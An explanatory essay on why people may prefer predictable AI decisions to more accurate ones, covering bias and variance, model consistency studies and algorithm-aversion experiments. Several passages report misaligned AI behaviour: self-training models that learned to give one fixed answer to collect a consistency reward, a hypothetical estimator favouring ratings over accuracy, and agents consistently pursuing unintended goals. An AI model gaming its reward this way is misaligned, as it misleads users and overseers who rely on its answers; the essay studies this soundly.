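# How people come to prefer predictable AI decisions over more accurate ones

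## What predictability and accuracy mean in an AI system

Predictability and accuracy are separate qualities of an AI system. A system is predictable if a person can foresee what it will do in a given case, and accurate if its average error is small. For example, one navigation app might always show an arrival time five minutes too early. Another might have smaller errors on average, but its estimate may be four minutes too early on Monday and three minutes too late on Tuesday, and the driver cannot tell beforehand which it will be. The second app is more accurate, but a driver might still prefer the first because they can correct for its error by leaving five minutes earlier.

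People face the same choice between a predictable system and a more accurate one wherever they rely on an AI system's answers. This raises the questions of whether people prefer the predictable system even when another makes fewer mistakes, and what happens if the consistent behaviour they rely on is wrong. A consistent error recurs in every case, and someone who never learns the right answer may mistake the consistency for correctness.

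### Four things "predictable" can mean

In ordinary speech the word covers at least four properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

Consistency means giving the same answer to like cases, or to the same case asked twice. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are often inconsistent. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three 2024 models on 500 questions distilled from US appeals cases on which the judges had split, each with two possible winners. Each model answered every question twenty times in identical words, with the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) at zero. Claude 3.5 still changed its choice of winner at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

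A model can give different replies to the same request even with the randomness off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to other people's traffic. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts the enormous number gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A difference like this can change one word of a reply, and the text after that word then changes too. According to the blogger msuiche, in *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, the company's researchers sent one model 1,000 identical requests and got 80 different replies, which matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces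 of words).

A varying answer is not always a fault, though. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that even a perfectly coherent system may vary if the question is ambiguous or if it has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations and asked each one 20 times. The ChatGPT and Claude models they tested took the same position all 20 times on 71% to 94% of the questions. The legal cases were close enough to divide real judges, which probably explains some of the switching on those questions.

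Stability means behaving the same way over time and across versions. A consistent system is not necessarily stable, since a calculation can repeat exactly on one machine and give a different result after a software upgrade, as Thinking Machines also notes. A coin is stable but inconsistent, because its odds stay the same over time while the results of individual tosses vary.

Predictability, in the strict sense, is how well a particular user can foresee what a system will do. A fixed formula with ten thousand terms is perfectly consistent, but the person it scores may find its output hard to predict. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) measured foresight directly with a video game in which a player lands a spaceship. The game was adjusted so that an AI and a human operator landed about equally well, and 119 participants watched the first half to three quarters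 of each landing and predicted whether it would succeed. Participants who knew which operator was flying correctly predicted 69.8% of the human's successful landings and 61.6% of the AI's. For failed landings, the figures were 65.9% and 54.2%. The AI's landings seem to have been harder to predict because, unlike people, it slid the ship in from the side. Participants believed they had predicted both operators equally well.

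What a person foresees may be the answer itself, or only whether the answer will be any good. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) deals with the latter and illustrates it with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. Car A's trouble depends on how winding the road is and car B's on how foggy it is, so a passenger can look out of the window and decide whether to set off. For cars C and D the passenger has to weigh both conditions together. Cars E and F fail in no simple pattern. The paper turns this into a definition, which in its simplest form is

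$$Q = \min_{\hat p \in F} \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat p, v)\right]$$

Here $v$ is how well the system did in a case, $\hat p$ is a forecast of $v$, $S$ is a penalty for a bad forecast, and $F$ is the set of available forecasters. Unpredictability $Q$ is the average penalty for the best forecaster in $F$. $Q$ depends on $F$ because a system may be predictable to an engineer with test data but unpredictable to a customer. If the system is random, some unpredictability remains for every forecaster. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is 0.7, and its average squared penalty is 0.21. $Q$ is zero for a system that is always right or always wrong.

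Engineers often use "predictability" more narrowly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) both use it to mean the match between a system's stated confidence and its results. For example, a system should be right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Such scores can help users foresee failures, but only if users see the scores and act on them.

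The last property is following announced rules. AI companies now publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. For Anthropic's models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that clear rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, while judgment copes better with situations the rules don't cover, "at some expense of predictability". Anthropic generally favours judgment but keeps firm rules for some cases, such as when errors would be very serious.

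Announced rules do not guarantee the other properties. In one of the legal questions, the test was whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. The models applied that test repeatedly but reached different conclusions about whether it was met. A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. Users can also foresee behavior that nobody announced, such as the optimistic navigation app running five minutes early.

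### Accuracy and the two parts of error

For yes-or-no questions, accuracy is usually the share of right answers. A model can have either accuracy or consistency without the other. In the legal test, Claude 3.5 was by far the most consistent model, but it agreed with the actual court 52.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o, a difference within the margin of error.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy. They run an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) on the same task several times and score its consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is its success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, and smaller models were often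 at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways of solving a task, which makes their results vary more from run to run.

For answers that are numbers, the usual measure is mean squared error: take each error, square it, and average. Squaring makes large errors count for more. It also lets the total split exactly into two parts. Write each error as $m + d$, where $m$ is the average error over all cases and $d$ is how far this particular error departs from that average. Then

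$$\mathbb{E}\left[(m+d)^2\right] = m^2 + 2m\,\mathbb{E}[d] + \mathbb{E}[d^2]$$

The departures average out to zero, so the middle term vanishes. What is left is

$$\text{mean squared error} = (\text{systematic error})^2 + \text{variance}$$

Systematic error, which statisticians call bias, is the part that goes in the same direction every time. Variance is the part that changes from case to case, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of the scatter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called the scatter "noise", described the equation as "completely trivial" but extremely important in Nesterak's interview, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. It matters because the two parts count equally towards the total, however different they feel to the people affected.

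Suppose two systems estimate how many days a garage will need for a repair.

| Repair | Days it really took | System A | A's error | System B | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | 12 | +2 | 8 | −2 |
| Van | 14 | 18 | +4 | 16 | +2 |
| Car | 20 | 24 | +4 | 18 | −2 |
| Van | 30 | 32 | +2 | 32 | +2 |

System A is on average 3 days too high, with a standard deviation of 1, so its mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10. System B has no systematic error and a standard deviation of 2, so its mean squared error is 0 + 4 = 4. B is the more accurate system by a wide margin. A is the more predictable one: its estimates always run high, by two to four days, while a customer with an estimate from B does not know whether to expect the vehicle early or late. (Anyone who knows about A's 3 days can subtract them, which changes the comparison.)

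Variance is often a good enough measure of unpredictability, but it doesn't account for what people can learn about a system's errors. B's estimates are two days too low for cars and two days too high for vans. A customer who spots this pattern can predict B's error exactly, even though the variance is 4. As with the six self-driving cars, how much scatter surprises people depends on their mental model, meaning their working idea of where a system is right and where it fails. Variance between cases also doesn't imply inconsistency, since B might return 8 days for the first car every time someone asks.

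### Preference, feedback and misaligned behaviour

Psychologists have mostly studied a related choice, between a person's judgment and an algorithm's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to choosing the person's judgment even though the algorithm performs better. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) named the opposite tendency, in which people give the same advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm. Neither tendency is the same as preferring a predictable AI to an accurate one. The choice alone does not show whether someone who picks a human expert over an algorithm wants an adviser whose mistakes are easier to foresee or has quite different reasons.

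Which errors people can see also depends on ground-truth feedback, which means learning after a decision what the right answer was. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate this with a shooting range. From the front of a target, a spectator sees both how tightly the shots cluster and how far the cluster lies from the bull's-eye. From the back, where no bull's-eye is marked, the spectator can still see the scatter but can't tell whether the shots are on target. A driver learns the right answer at the end of every trip, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. Someone in the bank's position might notice System B's scatter by comparing similar cases, but would miss System A's steady error of 3.

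Misaligned behaviour serves aims other than those the system's developers and users intend. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) relate it to the two parts of error, treating systematic error as the mark of a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal and variance as the mark of one that fails haphazardly. They measure the share of total error that comes from variance over repeated attempts at the same task, rather than over different cases. If the scatter in the garage example came from repeated attempts, that share would be 10% for System A and 100% for System B. In their tests, the share grew as models reasoned for longer, which led them to expect that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a bad goal. Graham and colleagues dispute the measure, and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite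 trend with model size on the same raw data. It is therefore unsettled how steady the failures of advanced systems will be.

Systematic error is different from misalignment. A rifle with a bent sight shoots to the left every time, but it has no goals. System A's extra 3 days might likewise come from old data. They might also come from training on customer ratings, if customers give higher marks when a vehicle is ready early. The system would then be favoring high ratings over accuracy. The estimates would look the same either way. Good reliability scores would not rule out misalignment, since Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while it pursues goals its users never intended.

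## When the predictable system is the better choice

A system with larger errors can be more useful than a more accurate one if its user knows what the errors will be. For example, a driver who knows that an app underestimates travel time by five minutes can leave five minutes early. Whether users can correct for errors in other settings depends mostly on whether they ever find out the right answer.

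### Correcting a known error

In the garage example, System A had a mean squared error of 10 and System B had 4. If a customer subtracts A's constant 3-day bias from every estimate, A's mean squared error falls to 1, its variance, so the corrected A is more accurate than B.

Customers usually have to work out the 3 days for themselves. Suppose a customer has seen how $n$ repairs turned out. They average A's errors on those repairs and subtract that average from the next estimate. If $d$ is how far each error departs from 3, and $\bar d$ is the average of the $n$ departures already seen, the error that remains is

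$$(3 + d_{n+1}) - (3 + \bar d) = d_{n+1} - \bar d$$

The 3s cancel, and they would cancel just as well if they were 30s. The remaining error has two sources. One is the scatter of the new repair, with a variance of 1. The other is the customer's imperfect idea of A's average error, with a variance of $1/n$, because averaging $n$ independent errors divides their variance by $n$. The variances add up:

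$$\text{mean squared error after correction} = 1 + \frac{1}{n}$$

A set of University of Maryland lecture notes, *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal distribution* (2005), gives the general result that a variance of $\sigma^2$ becomes $\sigma^2(n+1)/n$ when errors follow a bell curve.

The corrected A therefore has a mean squared error of 2 after one outcome and 1.25 after four, against 4 for B. One repair is enough to make A the better choice because its variance is so small. If its variance were 3, the corrected error would be 6 after one outcome and 4 after three, and A would have a lower error than B only after the fourth. B has no systematic error to remove, so a customer who "corrects" it after one repair only adds noise and doubles its mean squared error to 8.

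Without feedback, A stays at 10 and B at 4, so a customer who prefers A gets worse estimates. Preferring A therefore helps the customer only when there is feedback. The gap is wider for anyone who adds up many estimates. Over 100 repairs, A overstates the total by about 300 days, while B's errors, if independent, mostly cancel and typically leave the total off by about 20 days.

AI training offers a close parallel. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) studied how a language model learns mathematics from marks that are sometimes wrong. Flipping up to 30% of the marks at random did not change the direction in which the model learned, because the errors cancelled across problems, but flipping the same share by a common rule based on answer length destroyed that direction.

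Even with feedback, users can correct a system's error only if the error stays the same and the answer is something they can adjust. If an upgrade removes A's 3-day error and customers keep subtracting 3 days, the mean squared error returns to 10. A yes-or-no answer can't be corrected by subtraction at all. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the extreme case of a classifier that puts the same label on everything. Its output is perfectly foreseeable, but users can find its mistakes only by solving the original problem themselves.

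Financial markets meet all of these conditions, since a company forecasts its profit every quarter and then reports the real figure. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Management Forecast Consistency*, imagine one manager whose forecasts are always three cents a share too low and another whose forecasts are one cent too low half the time and one cent too high the other half. The second manager is more accurate, but an investor can get the exact figure from the first manager's forecast by adding three cents.

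They then looked at 6,813 real quarterly forecasts from 2002 to 2010, each from a chief executive with at least six forecasts in the previous two years. After an adjustment for predictable bias, share prices and analysts' estimates moved more in response to forecasts from managers whose past errors had been consistent. This effect was roughly two to five times as large as the effect of past accuracy. Consistency affected share prices when the bias was large enough to notice and in companies with many institutional investors, as would be expected if investors were correcting the forecasts. In companies with few institutional investors, accuracy mattered and consistency had no detectable effect.

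This is good evidence that some people prefer a correctable error to a smaller one. But the forecasters were human, and the people who used their consistency were mostly professionals who had a long record of outcomes to work from. Most users of an AI system have much less information about its past performance.

### Consistency as a sign of skill

Someone who never sees the right answer might still prefer a consistent adviser, reasoning that people who know what they are doing don't keep changing their minds. Falk and Zimmermann (2011) turned this intuition into a two-period model in *Preferences for Consistency*.

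In each of two periods, a person publicly chooses Red or Blue. The same colour is right for them both times. Skilled people know which it is, while unskilled people start with no idea and receive a private hint before each choice. The hints are right more often than not, and the second is at least as reliable as the first. The audience knows only that a share $\alpha$ of people are skilled.

Suppose first that nobody cares what the audience thinks. Skilled people make the same choice twice, while unskilled people follow their latest hint (at least when the second hint is the stronger one). If the first hint is 60% reliable and the second 80%, the two hints agree 56% of the time, and that is how often an unskilled person repeats their choice. If half of all people are skilled, seeing someone repeat a choice should raise the audience's estimate of the probability that they are skilled from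 50% to 64%.

Now let people care about their reputation. A person gains 1 for a right choice and loses $\beta$ times the probability, in the audience's eyes, that they are unskilled. The first choice is still honest, since a single choice reveals nothing about skill. The trouble starts in the second period, with an unskilled person who chose Red and whose new hint points to Blue. Let $l$ be the probability they now give to Red, which is at most one half. If they switch, the audience concludes that they are unskilled. If they repeat Red, and everyone else in their position does too, the audience learns nothing and still puts the probability that they are unskilled at $1-\alpha$. The expected payoffs are

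$$\text{repeat: } l - \beta(1-\alpha) \qquad\qquad \text{switch: } (1-l) - \beta$$

so repeating is at least as good when

$$\alpha\beta \ge 1 - 2l$$

With the same 60% and 80% hints, $l$ is about 0.27. If half of people are skilled, the condition holds once $\beta$ reaches about 0.91. An unskilled person who values reputation that much will repeat a choice they think is 73% likely to be wrong. Everyone then repeats their choice, so repetition is no longer evidence of skill.

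Falk and Zimmermann tested this with a tedious task. Participants looked at a text of 1,966 letters for 60 seconds and then estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared. They did this for two texts, which they knew contained the same number of e's, though they didn't know the number was 233. In the main version, 32 other participants, called "principals", each chose one of two estimators to do a third task and earned more if that person did it well. The principals saw only how far apart each estimator's first two answers were. The estimators knew this in advance, and the chosen one received €10 on top of their pay for accuracy. A control group of 72 people made the same two estimates with no principals involved.

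Three quarters of the principals picked the estimator whose two answers were closer together. In the control group, a smaller gap did go with better estimates (the correlation between the gap and the total error was 0.43). Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because two answers 60 apart can't both be close to the correct value of 233, although two answers that are close together can both be far from it.

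Estimators who wanted to be chosen took advantage of this. Their average gap was 17.3, compared with 53.8 in the control group, and the gap was no longer significantly related to accuracy. The principals were rewarding a signal that stopped working once estimators knew it was being used to choose between them. The two economists later published the model and a principal-agent experiment as *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017).

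Looking consistent can also make an adviser less accurate. In another of their experiments, 54 people estimated the number of peas in a bowl and received a useful hint, the average guess of an earlier group. Those who had already given the experimenter an estimate used the hint much less, and their final answers were on average 512 peas further from the true number, 3,000, than the answers of people who had not.

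An AI model can also come to favor consistency over accuracy without any concern for its reputation, simply because its training rewards consistency. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. But on one problem set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to end its replies with the same answer almost regardless of the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, gives its final answer as 0, and receives full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

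Users who test a chatbot by repeating a question also rely on this signal. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that models repeated every time from those that varied. Larger models made far fewer varying errors than small ones, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. A detector that looks for disagreement between answers did well on the varying errors. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it gave a wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a right one 88% of the time. For repeated errors, it did so 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

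Asking a different model is a better test than asking the same one again, because agreement between advisers is informative only to the extent that their errors are independent. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated an error every time. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may share more or fewer of their mistakes.

### Planning, checking and blame

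Being able to foresee a decision also helps people plan, even when the decision is wrong. Suppose a city offers grants to shops. A thousand shopkeepers are interested, 400 of them will be refused, and preparing an application costs £200. A published points formula would make 120 wrong decisions. An AI model would make 80, but nobody could tell in advance what it would decide. With the formula, the 400 can see that they would be refused and skip the application, which saves £80,000 in exchange for 40 more wrong decisions. The formula is better overall unless a wrong decision costs more than £2,000.

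A predictable system therefore tends to be the better choice when many people can act on its decisions beforehand, when its mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse, and when the gap in accuracy is small. A hospital would struggle to justify a less accurate cancer test on these grounds, because patients can do little to plan around a misdiagnosis, even a foreseeable one. Predictability also helps people who want to game the system. If the formula favours shops with fewer than five employees, some larger shops will cut staff or underreport their numbers to qualify.

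A predictable system is also easier to check. An official can run the formula again on the same data, and a different result means that somebody made a mistake. If a system's answers normally vary, the official can't tell a typing error from ordinary variation. A refused shopkeeper can contest the decision by pointing to a competitor with the same score who got the money. But these checks only show whether the city applied the formula correctly, so decisions from a bad formula will pass as long as the city followed it.

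*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance, partly because people can then avoid using a system on cases it can't handle. In one example, a small program predicted which data-formatting tasks several versions of GPT-3 would fail. Skipping the tasks it gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Predictability can't be the only goal, though, because a system that always fails is also predictable.

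The paper also argues that an unpredictable system makes it harder for a victim to prove a claim, because liability for damage often depends on whether someone could have foreseen the risk. An organisation will find a foreseeable error harder to excuse, but its officials can explain any single decision more easily if they followed a fixed formula than if they followed an opaque model. That could make officials prefer the formula even where it does more harm.

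The people who benefit from a predictable system are often not the people harmed by its errors. A bank with a steady rule can train its staff quickly and give every refused customer the same explanation. If the rule undercounts irregular income, it disadvantages the same freelancers each time they apply, whereas random errors would give them a chance on the second attempt.

The stock market has a similar problem. Hilary and Hsu, in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, found that analysts deliberately set their forecasts too low to make their errors more consistent, and that consistent analysts are less likely to be demoted. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Analyst Forecasts*, Hilary describes this as a tacit exchange in which companies help analysts form the right expectations, and analysts publish figures that the companies can then beat. Institutional investors recognize the bias, but small investors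 may take the forecasts at face value.

System A's extra 3 days could work the same way. The garage sees hundreds of repairs and knows about the error, while a customer who comes in once a year has little chance to learn it. The customer pays for 3 extra days of car hire, and the garage gets a reputation for finishing early. The garage could easily subtract the 3 days itself, so if it leaves them in, the predictability is probably worth more to the garage than to its customers.

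## Experiments and surveys on choosing between people and algorithms

People choosing between an algorithm and a human are usually willing to rely on the algorithm at first, but many abandon it after seeing it make mistakes, even if the human makes bigger ones.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues showed this in five studies in which people bet money on the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human. In three of the studies, participants forecast how well real business students had done compared with their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. The model had the same information as the participants and made smaller errors than they did in every study.

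| Study | Participants | Forecast | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Student's percentile | Participant's own forecasts | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| 2 | 206 | Student's percentile | Participant's own forecasts | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 3a | 410 | State's rank | Participant's own forecast | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 3b | 1,036 | State's rank | Participant's own forecast | 4.3 | 8.3 |
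| 4 | 354 | Student's percentile | Another participant's forecasts | 22.0 | 26.6 |

Study 1 began with a practice round of 15 students. One group forecast each student's percentile and then saw the right answer. A second group saw the model's forecast and the right answer, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose to be paid for either their own forecasts or the model's on all of the next ten students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer earned $1. Studies 3a, 3b and 4 used the same four groups, but participants in 3a and 3b were paid for a single forecast about one state, earning $1 minus 15 cents for each rank of error.

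In all four of these studies, people who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it. Watching a human forecast did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the human. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who watched both the model and the human had seen the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. The drop in bets on the model remained statistically significant in three of the four studies when the minority who had seen the human do better were excluded.

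The drop in the share of people betting on the model after watching it was largest in Study 1 and smaller in the airline task. In Study 3b, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63% of those who had not watched the model bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Betting on the human cost participants money in every group. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

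Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, the two groups that had not watched the model gave it 3.04 and 3.17, while the two that had watched it gave it 2.49 and 2.63. Seeing their own results barely affected participants' confidence in their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. The model's mistakes were smaller on average than the participants' own, which makes the harsher reaction to them harder to justify.

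Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, though. In Study 1, people who skipped the practice thought the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time, while those who saw only the model's forecasts thought 28%. The model's average earnings imply that the true figure was about 18%, so seeing its forecasts made people more realistic. In 15 practice forecasts, the model would typically have come within five percentiles about three times and the participant about twice, a difference that is easy to miss. That can't explain the results of the airline studies, where the participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

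Confidence did not fully explain people's choices either, since most of those who were equally confident in the two forecasters bet on the human, particularly if they had watched the model. Pride in one's own judgment may explain part of this, since people seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger in Study 4 than against themselves in Study 1. In Study 2, where everyone watched both forecasters, participants were less likely to choose the model if they could earn the dollar by coming within 20 percentiles. The easier target raised their confidence in themselves but not in the model.

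### Being able to adjust the answer

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports four studies on how to get people to use a model they know is imperfect. In the first, 288 participants forecast the percentiles of 20 high-school students on a maths test, after learning that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule the model completely on 10 of the 20 students.

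How much participants could adjust the model hardly affected how many chose it. In the third study, 47% chose a model they couldn't adjust, compared with 71% if they could adjust it by 10 percentiles, 71% if they could adjust it by 5, and 68% if they could adjust it by 2. The model's average error was 17.5 percentiles, so even a participant who moved every forecast the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would still be off by about 15.5. Participants with this option moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

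People seem to have wanted a say in the forecast more than they wanted to correct it. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) list a desire for agency among the causes of aversion, along with a tendency to react more harshly to algorithms' errors than to people's. They also describe an experiment by Cheng and Chouldechova in which letting people choose the method for training a model reduced aversion about as much as letting them adjust its output.

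Being able to adjust a model's forecasts also made people more tolerant of errors. In the fourth study, some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged for ten students, while others could adjust them. Everyone then learned how far off their forecasts had been. Only those who had to use the forecasts unchanged became significantly less satisfied with the process and less confident in it. For the next ten students, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to rely on the model completely, compared with 12% of those who had not.

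Small adjustments did little harm. In that second round, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as people who left them alone (18.2) and much better than people who ignored the model (24.5). People chose their own methods, so the more careful forecasters may have picked the better ones. Large adjustments were riskier. In the second study, which used the airline task, people who could overrule half of the forecasts chose the model far more often than people who couldn't change any, but their forecasts were no more accurate.

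### When people give an algorithm more weight

Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in six experiments that mostly measured how far people move towards a piece of advice. Participants make an estimate, receive the advice and then make a final estimate. Their weight on advice is

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

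The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0%, if they ignore it, to 100%, if they adopt it completely. For example, a person who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is told 163 and settles on 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so they gave it a weight of 45%.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound too low. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The first group gave the advice 45% weight and the second 30%. The results were similar when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (37% and 21%) and how much one stranger would enjoy another's looks, humour and company on a date (38% and 26%). The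 researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgment and decision making, to predict the dating result. On average, the academics expected human advice to receive 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's.

When participants could pick their adviser, 75% chose the algorithm over another participant. Using the airline task from the 2015 studies, Logg and colleagues found that 88% of people preferred to bet on the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% preferred it to themselves. People who reject an algorithm in favour of their own judgment may therefore just be overconfident.

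Experienced forecasters did not show this appreciation for algorithms. The researchers gave four questions to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in US national security. One was the question about the photograph, and the others asked for the probability of future events, such as whether Britain would formally start leaving the EU by a certain date. The public gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to people's, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

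Appreciation in this sense is only relative, since people can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment, participants learned that an algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. One person's guess adds almost nothing to such an average, so they should have adopted the advice almost completely, but they gave it a weight of 34%. Participants gave advice from one randomly chosen person a weight of 24%, when the best weight would have been about 50%.

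The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. People in the appreciation experiments never saw how well the algorithm performed. Neither did the 2015 participants who skipped the practice, and they also either preferred the model or were split. A driver who gets feedback on every trip is therefore more likely to turn against an app than a bank employee without such feedback is to turn against a loan model, even if the loan model is worse.

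MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, which found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for a decision tailored to the individual. If either condition fails, they tend to prefer the human. For example, patients may reject a more accurate AI for diagnosing skin cancer because they want someone to consider their particular circumstances. Sunstein and Gaffe similarly report that people trusted algorithms with driving directions and weather forecasts but not with writing songs or recommending romantic partners.

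The effect of watching a model make mistakes fits this account easily, since mistakes make the model seem less capable. The dating experiment is harder to explain because attraction is very personal. Perhaps participants saw less need for a personal touch because they were predicting a stranger's feelings rather than looking for a partner themselves.

Language models add another complication because people can discuss their own circumstances with them. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants didn't choose their adviser, but they rated the chatbot nearly one standard deviation higher than the human for both trustworthiness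 and rationality.

The chatbot's higher ratings had no detectable effect on what people did with the money. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. This may be because the chatbot and the human advisers suggested almost the same amount when they suggested one at all. The chatbot also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans, so its ratings may reflect effort and agreement as much as any belief that it was right. The decision had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow a chatbot to a better one. But Maier and colleagues cite economic games from the same year, by Babin and Chauhan, in which people preferred human advice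 and acted more generously after receiving it.

### What people say they would choose

Surveys can vary accuracy, speed and price separately, which is hard to do with real decisions. Bambauer and Risch, in *Worse Than Human?*, collected 3,971 responses from Americans who imagined awaiting a decision about a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial, a traffic fine or a coffee-shop gift card. The survey randomly assigned each person to a human or an algorithm, described both and offered a chance to switch.

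When the error rates were unknown and the terms were equal, 65% of respondents chose the human. But with error rates still unknown, 65% chose the algorithm if it was faster or offered better terms. When one decision maker had a high error rate and the other a low one, at least 74% chose the more accurate one, whether that was the human or the algorithm. Some of the rest probably kept the decision maker the survey had first assigned them. Overall, 62% of people who started with the algorithm kept it, and 58% of those who started with the human kept the human.

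Some respondents would also give up accuracy for money. When the terms were equal, 17% chose an algorithm with a high error rate over a human with a low one. The share doubled to 34% when the algorithm came with better terms, such as a $200 fine instead of $300. The survey did not test whether respondents would also give up accuracy for a decision they could foresee.

The respondents had nothing at stake, however, because they earned 50 cents whichever decision maker they chose. Bambauer and Risch acknowledge that the trade-offs were imaginary. More than twenty people did face a real decision by an algorithm, when the software rejected their responses and they were not going to be paid. They wrote to the researchers to ask for a human to overrule it. They had already lost, so they might have appealed against a human's decision too, but their reaction illustrates how people can accept an algorithm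 in principle and object when its decision goes against them.

People don't always act on the preferences they state, even when the stakes are small. In the 2015 studies, many participants expressed equal confidence in the model and the human, then bet on the human. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people followed their intuition while admitting that another answer was more likely to be right. Similarly, the meta-analysis found more appreciation of AI in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour.

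A survey that describes an error rate as "low" also doesn't show respondents individual errors. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that good performance data could win over people with moral objections to algorithms, and cite preliminary survey evidence from Sunstein and Lucia Reisch. That may work for people who only see a summary. Participants in the 2015 study could compare the model with the human case by case, which is better evidence than a summary, but seeing it made many of them less willing to use the model.

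### Indirect evidence about predictability

None of these experiments isolates a preference for predictability, since people may prefer a human for many other reasons. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from questions that Dietvorst and colleagues added to four of their studies. Participants rated the model as better than the human at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

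These ratings suggest that people did not want consistency above all. Those who had watched the model still tended to turn away from it, and the human qualities they praised involve change. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people see algorithms as better on average but too rigid to avoid mistakes in particular cases. On that view, consistency counts against the algorithm because a person who sees a mistake coming cannot stop it.

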